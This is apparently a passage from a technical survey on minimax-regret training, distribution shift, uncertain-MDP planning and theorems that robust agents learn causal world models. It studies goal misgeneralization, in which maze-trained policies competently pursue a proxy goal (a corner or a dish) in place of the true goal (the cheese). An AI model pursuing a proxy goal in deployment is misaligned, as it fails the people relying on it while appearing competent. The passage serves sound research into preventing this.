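1. Find a policy that minimizes worst-case regret over all levels, and note which levels the level-chooser used.
2. Fix the policy's behavior in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Play the game again on the remaining levels, changing only the policy's behavior in other situations.
4. Repeat until the level-chooser has used every level.

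The regret on earlier levels stays the same in each round, and the worst-case regret on the remaining levels falls or stays the same. In the example, the second round would teach the policy to solve ordinary mazes. The resulting policy is not always optimal on the later levels, because they may begin with observations that also occur on earlier levels, where its behavior is already fixed. Step 4 is also impractical with many levels. In experiments with a high floor, ReMiDi, an approximate version of the method, kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

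### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can fail in a new environment by becoming incompetent, or by remaining competent but acting as though it had a different goal. Researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralization*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a policy that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first policy still goes efficiently to the corner but does not reach the cheese.

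Let $R$ be the true goal (cheese) and $\tilde R$ the *proxy goal* (corner). A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. A *proxy-distinguishing shift* has three parameters:

- $\alpha$ is the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training, and all other training levels are non-distinguishing.
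- $\beta$, which is larger than $\alpha$, is the corresponding share in deployment.
- $C$ is the size of the shortfall that defines a distinguishing level.

Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can go wrong when a policy comes within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best value of its training objective.

Their Theorem 1 covers training for average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return. One such policy optimizes the proxy on every level and, where several policies do so on a distinguishing level, follows one that is bad for the true goal. It loses nothing on the other levels, so its training shortfall is at most $\alpha\cdot 1\le\varepsilon$. In deployment,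 it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

Theorem 2 covers minimax regret. If the policy can see the level, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best in deployment. A policy that sees the level can use the best behavior for each one, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

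### A numerical instance

Suppose the mouse earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, and can always reach both the cheese and the corner. The cheese is away from the corner on 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels, so $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$. Let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=0.9$.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Highest regret on any level |
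|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The policy of going to the corner is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, so training for average return may stop there. By Theorem 1, some policy this close to the best has a deployment shortfall above $\beta C=0.81$, and the corner policy's shortfall is 0.90. Minimax regret rules out the corner policy because its worst-case regret is 1, above the limit of 0.01.

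The density-ratio bound from an earlier section gives the same number. The mouse sees the whole maze, so this is an input shift, and one policy is best on every level. Levels with the cheese outside the corner are 90 times as common in deployment as in training. If those levels are otherwise alike in training and deployment, regret can grow by a factor of at most 90, from 0.01 to 0.90, and the corner policy reaches that limit. To guarantee deployment regret of at most 0.01 from average training return alone, that return would have to be within about 0.0001 of the best possible.

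The two theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but it is harder to achieve in Theorem 2. An average shortfall of 0.01 is compatible with complete failure on 1% of levels, while a worst-case regret of 0.01 requires near-optimal behavior on all of them. Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy is compatible with the training objective. Whether training finds that policy depends on which behavior is easier to learn. Theorem 2 does not rely on the proxy goal, so its guarantee also covers any other cause of failure on levels in the family.

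### The converse and the effect of partial observation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for *every* distribution over levels, its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Together with Theorem 2, this makes near-minimax regret equivalent to robustness to every possible shift when levels are visible. A developer who needs robustness to only one known shift has other options, such as training directly on the deployment levels.

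The guarantee weakens if the level-chooser is imperfect. If it always finds a distribution whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the deployment shortfall can be as large as $\varepsilon+\eta$. It can weaken much more if the policy cannot see the level. The limit then becomes $\varepsilon+g$, where

$$g=\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)\;-\;\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{deployment}}\,[G(\pi;\theta)].$$

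This gap is the floor for all levels minus the lowest average regret possible in deployment. If deployment consists only of Beukman and colleagues' ordinary mazes, and one policy can solve them all, the second term is 0. The first is 1 because of the T-mazes, so $g=1$. Complete failure on an ordinary maze gives a regret of only 0.9, so the guarantee is vacuous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest fixing this with a refinement like Beukman and colleagues'.

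### Grid-world experiments

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on 13-by-13 grids with random walls. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on 256 mostly distinguishing levels. Domain randomization needed a substantial share of distinguishing levels to learn the true goal:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
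|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored highly on the proxy goal when the two goals required different behavior. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than failing to learn the task.

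The regret-based methods were PLR and ACCEL, each tested with two estimates of regret. One estimate subtracts the policy's latest average return from the highest return seen on the level, much like MaxMC. The other replaces the highest return seen with the exact best possible return, which a search algorithm can calculate for these small mazes but not for most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. It achieved this by making distinguishing levels far more common in the training buffer than in the original distribution.

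Regret-based training still failed in several cases:

- **Very rare distinguishing levels.** Every other combination had a threshold below which it learned the proxy. PLR with the estimated best return was the least robust overall.
- **Misleading estimates.** In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated best return did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have ten keys but only three chests, so a policy rarely earns a high return by chance. The highest return seen was too low, and so was the estimated regret.
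- **No distinguishing levels at all.** At 0%, all the main methods failed. A version of ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese.
- **Blind spots.** Some policies that did well on average still missed the cheese when it was in particular places.

Longer training did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually learned the true goal at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Comparing by training steps slightly favors the regret-based methods, since each step took them about twice as long in the two cheese environments.

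The results also depend on how the input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, six layers of the policy's input show the position of the dish and only one shows the position of the cheese, which makes the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. An earlier study of a different game found that a 2% share was enough to prevent the problem. The thresholds in the table are therefore specific to these environments.

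### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training system can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there, but not that the developer knows the proxy goal or can recognize these levels.

The first assumption is essential. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies in the training environments but diverge strongly elsewhere. If training guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves well in those environments, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Regret doesn't help because both kinds of agent have zero regret on every training level. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also limited training to cheese positions near the corner and tested with cheese anywhere. Regret-based training helped in some cases, but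 Theorem 2 does not cover this test because the new positions were outside the family.

The second assumption may be harder to satisfy in realistic tasks. Distinguishing levels are unusual situations, where a reward function that a developer wrote for ordinary situations is more likely to be wrong. Regret-based training concentrates on these levels, so it could reinforce the error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They are more optimistic about finding the levels, because more capable AI systems should also be better at choosing them.

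Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring safety against the best possible policy. A policy that falls short of the best may still improve on having no AI system, or it may do great damage, and regret alone does not distinguish these cases. They propose two other reference values. The *baseline value* is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the return of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, and is typically far below the baseline. A policy is more catastrophic the further its return falls from the baseline value toward the orthogonal value. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

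The objection is strongest when regret is large. Suppose the baseline return is 60. A policy with a regret of 30 leaves people better off if the best possible return is 100, because it achieves 70, but worse off if the best is 80, because it achieves only 50. A very small regret is more informative if the agent could have matched the baseline by doing nothing. The best return is then at least the baseline, so a policy with a regret of 1 is at most 1 below the baseline. Theorem 2 would therefore rule out catastrophe on this definition when $\varepsilon$ is small, but the experiments above did not always achieve a small worst-case regret.

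### Planning with uncertain models

Environment design methods train a policy on simulated experience, but when the environment is small enough to write down, a planner can calculate a policy instead. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the cost of each step. In an *uncertain* MDP, the probabilities and costs are known only to lie in given sets, and each combination of values is a possible model.

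Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret when the task is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. They calculate regret recursively. For any one model, let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the lowest expected cost if the first action is $a$. Regret from $s$ then satisfies

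$$\mathrm{Reg}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Reg}(s')\Big].$$

The difference $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of an optimal action, and the last term is the future regret. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the goal and finds the exact minimax-regret policy if the uncertainties at different states are independent.

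When the uncertainties are linked, the step-by-step calculation can be misleading. Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips and must choose both routes in advance. Road A has a loss of 1 in dry weather and 5 in wet weather, and road B always has a loss of 3. The weather is unknown but the same for both trips.

| Roads | Regret if dry | Regret if wet | Highest regret if the weather could change between trips |
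|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, then B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, then B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Using each road once halves the worst-case regret. A calculation that treats the trips as independent misses this, because it allows wet weather on the first trip and dry weather on the second, and gives all three plans the same worst-case regret. Rigter and colleagues address the problem with *options*, which combine several steps into one decision. In this example, using an option covering both trips would find the better plan. Longer options give better policies but take more computation. In their tests on artificial and real-world problems, the method did significantly better than earlier ones.

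Some versions of the problem are hard even when probabilities vary independently for each state and action. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers one such version, in which policies always take the same action in a given state and models never return to an earlier state. Deciding whether any such policy keeps its regret below a given limit belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. The planner has to find one policy that passes a test against every rival policy in every model, and the numbers of policies and models can both be enormous. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) works with a few policies instead of one. If the delivery robot had two plans and received a weather report before departure, it could use road A twice in dry weather and road B twice in wet weather, and its regret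 would be zero.

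## What low regret under many shifts reveals about an agent

The theorems discussed so far take an algorithm and some data, and bound the regret of the resulting policy. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume a regret bound. They suppose that an agent has low regret after every shift in a large family, regardless of how it achieved this, and ask what its decisions then reveal about the environment.

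Their agent may change its policy after each shift. It knows which shift $\sigma$ has occurred and chooses a policy $f_\sigma$ for it. The premise is that

$$R_{P_\sigma}(f_\sigma)-R^*_{P_\sigma}\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma,$$

where $P_\sigma$ is the distribution after the shift and $\Sigma$ is the set of shifts. DRO and MRO instead look for one policy for the whole family, whose worst-case regret often cannot reach zero. This agent's can, because it may use the best policy for each shift.

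Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, and must still make good decisions from the first day.

### Causal models and local shifts

Suppose that half of a ward's patients have a stomach infection. Ulcers affect 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the others, so half of all the patients have an ulcer. A doctor who cannot test for either condition must decide whether to give everyone a painkiller. For each patient, giving the drug has a loss of 0.4 from side effects, minus 1 for each condition the patient has. Giving nothing has a loss of 0, and a negative loss is a gain. This is a numerical version of an example that Richens and Everitt describe in general terms.

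The percentages do not show whether infections cause ulcers or ulcers cause infections. A *causal model* settles this. It consists of a diagram with an arrow to each variable from its direct causes, and a table of the variable's probabilities for each combination of those causes. An *intervention* is a change from outside to how a variable gets its value, such as curing every infection. To predict its effect, one replaces the table for that variable and keeps all the others. If an intervention fixes the variables $X$ at values $x$, the remaining variables have the distribution

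$$P(v\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\prod_{i\notin X}P(v_i\mid \text{direct causes of }v_i).$$

The two possible causal models agree on every patient record, but they can call for opposite decisions after an intervention:

| Intervention | Drug's expected loss if infections cause ulcers | Drug's expected loss if ulcers cause infections |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 (give) | −0.6 (give) |
| Cure every infection | 0.2 (do not give) | −0.1 (give) |
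| Cure every ulcer | −0.1 (give) | 0.2 (do not give) |

If infections cause ulcers, curing the infections reduces the share of patients with ulcers from 50% to 20%. Otherwise, the share stays at 50%. A doctor who has only the old records can't tell which is true, so the doctor's regret after the infections are gone can be as high as 0.07, even when choosing at random with the best odds. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. Data from the new ward could help, since counting the remaining ulcers would show whether infections cause them.

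A *local shift* replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. It can set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or swap yes and no if the variable is binary. A *mixture* of local shifts applies one of several local shifts, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Richens and Everitt use these shifts because they are well defined whichever way the arrows in the causal graph point. Mixtures can produce any joint distribution of the environment's variables.

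### The three theorems

The theorems assume that the variables have finitely many values and include every common cause, and that the loss function is known. They also assume that the decision does not influence any part of the environment that affects the loss, and that no single policy is optimal under every distribution.

1. **Optimal agents.** For almost all such tasks, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local shifts determine the causal diagram and the joint distribution of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the loss. This includes variables that the agent never observes.
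2. **Agents with regret of at most $\delta$.** Their policies determine an approximate model. The error in each probability is at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero at $\delta=0$ and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The recovered diagram contains no false arrows but may lack those for weak effects.
3. **The converse.** A correct causal model is enough to find the optimal policy after any of these shifts, and for any loss that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the resulting regret grows linearly in $\varepsilon$.

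Together, the theorems show that low regret under all these shifts is equivalent to having an approximately correct causal model. Richens and Everitt note that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. The 1970 theorem is often summarized more strongly, as showing that every good controller of a system must be a model of it.

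### Finding where the decision flips

The proof shows how an observer can recover the model from the agent's decisions. In the example, the observer knows the loss function and can choose the shifts but never sees who has an infection or an ulcer.

Suppose infections do cause ulcers. After a cure for all infections, an optimal doctor gives no drug. The observer then picks a second intervention that makes the drug clearly worthwhile, such as removing every infection and giving every patient an ulcer, under which the drug's loss is −0.6. Next, the observer mixes the two, with probability $q$ on the cure and $1-q$ on the second intervention. If $L$ is the drug's unknown loss after the cure, its expected loss under the mixture is

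$$qL-0.6(1-q).$$

The doctor gives the drug when $q$ is small and stops at $q=0.75$, where this expression is zero. Solving for $L$ gives 0.2. The loss is also 0.4 minus the share of patients with ulcers, so that share must be 20%.

The same method works after an intervention that infects everyone. The observer mixes this intervention with one that cures both conditions, and the doctor's decision flips at $q\approx0.22$, which implies that 80% of patients now have ulcers. Changing the infection rate changes the ulcer rate, so there is an arrow from infections to ulcers. Forcing ulcers to be present or absent leaves the infection rate at 50%, so there is no arrow from ulcers to infections.

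With more variables, the proof works backward from the loss, recovering the tables for the loss's direct causes and then for their causes. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition that an agent that controls the outcome despite disturbances must account for each layer of causes in turn.

A doctor with some regret may flip too early or too late. With $\delta=0.05$, the flip after the cure can occur anywhere from $q=0.69$ to $q=0.81$, so the observer's estimate of the ulcer rate falls between 13% and 26%. With $\delta=0.01$, the estimate falls between 19% and 21%. Once $\delta$ reaches 0.2, the doctor could give the drug under every one of these mixtures and never flip.

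Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied its regret bound. With the bound set at 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is encouraging, but the agents' policies were calculated rather than learned through training, and the method had to choose between only two causal diagrams.

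### Why a limit on the performance drop is not enough

A policy that is equally bad under every shift has no performance drop. For example, a doctor who never gives the painkiller has a loss of 0 under every shift, but a regret of 0.6 before any shift and 1.6 if every patient has both conditions. This doctor makes the same decision whichever way the causal arrow points, so an observer can't infer the arrow's direction from the doctor's decisions.

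Requiring low regret before the shift too does not solve the problem. When a shift cures both conditions, there is no pain left to relieve, so even an ideal doctor's expected loss rises from −0.6 to 0. The limit on the drop therefore has to be at least 0.6. A doctor who gives the drug before any shift and never afterward then meets both requirements, and the doctor's choices again reveal nothing about what causes what.

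A limit on absolute loss is not enough either. The doctor who never gives the drug has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and so satisfies the DRO criterion. The proof requires low regret against the best policy for *each* distribution, because only this forces the agent to change its decision near the point where the best decision changes.

### What the premise demands

The words "almost all" exclude environments in which effects cancel exactly or never matter to the decision. For instance, if one variable affects only the variance of another, and the expected loss depends only on the second variable's mean, no shift in the first will change the best decision. Such cases have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and losses are drawn from a smooth distribution. However, effects can still nearly cancel, and an agent can miss them and still have small regret.

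The range of shifts required is a more serious limit. The agent must have low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and under all mixtures of those interventions. Low regret at five hospitals is much weaker evidence of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorems do not establish how much. Changes in which patients a hospital admits are also hard to describe as interventions, although they are a common source of shift in medicine.

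The *Illustrated Summary* objects that the agent in the theorems receives the intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to sense that something has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that can do the task without this information could also ignore it, so the harder task requires everything the easier one does.

The logic is sound, but the premise becomes much harder to satisfy. In the example, a doctor who sees nothing and doesn't know the shift has a worst-case regret of at least 0.32, which is too high for the method to recover the ulcer rate. The theorems are therefore most informative about agents that either know the shift or can infer it well from what they observe.

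An agent cannot always infer which shift has occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, note that if a fair coin starts to land on heads 75% of the time, at least two different interventions could be responsible. Their planner keeps probabilities for both the current state and the shift, and updates them after each observation. They prove that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. But the planner starts with a causal model, so the result doesn't show whether low regret requires one.

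Richens and Everitt say an agent has "learned" a model if its policies contain the same information as the model. An enormous table listing the best decision for every mixture would qualify, even if nothing in it resembled a causal diagram.

### Agents that affect their environment

The theorems cover a sepsis alarm if the loss depends on whether the patient already has sepsis, but not if it depends on whether the patient survives, because an alarm leads to treatment, which can affect survival. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to decisions that change the environment.

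A workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, requires an optimal agent and an observer who already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and their probability tables. The method takes the direct effects of the agent's actions as given and recovers the rest of the environment. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The workshop version leaves agents with nonzero regret to future work.

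The method extends to tasks with many steps if the observer analyzes two consecutive steps at a time and treats the earlier decision as part of the environment. With several agents, one robust agent can be enough for the observer to recover the model and work out the best policies for the others.

### Many goals instead of many shifts

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent sees the current state, and its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The paper assumes that the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, which is a relative regret bound.

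The proof again looks for a flip. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability $p$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to state $s'$. The agent can choose between two goals: to try the action 100 times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times, or to reach it more than $k$ times. Each goal requires a different first move, which reveals the agent's choice. If $p=0.3$, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ is around 30. In general, the observer can estimate $p$ with an error of at most

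$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents whose goals concern only the next state need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal decisions for these goals give no information about the probabilities.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's worst-case premise. But as the agents learned to handle longer goals with low *average* regret, the average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts. The premise may therefore be stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

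Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose two variables always change together at each step. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probabilities of their next values, but to predict what happens after someone intervenes on one, it also needs to know which causes the other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could satisfy the bound by choosing between the two goals by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

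The extension also covers agents that cannot see the state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. Only the agent's first move depends on $p$. After that, it can act at random and will eventually have tried the action as often as the goal requires. The goals also refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would not need to know the hidden environment.
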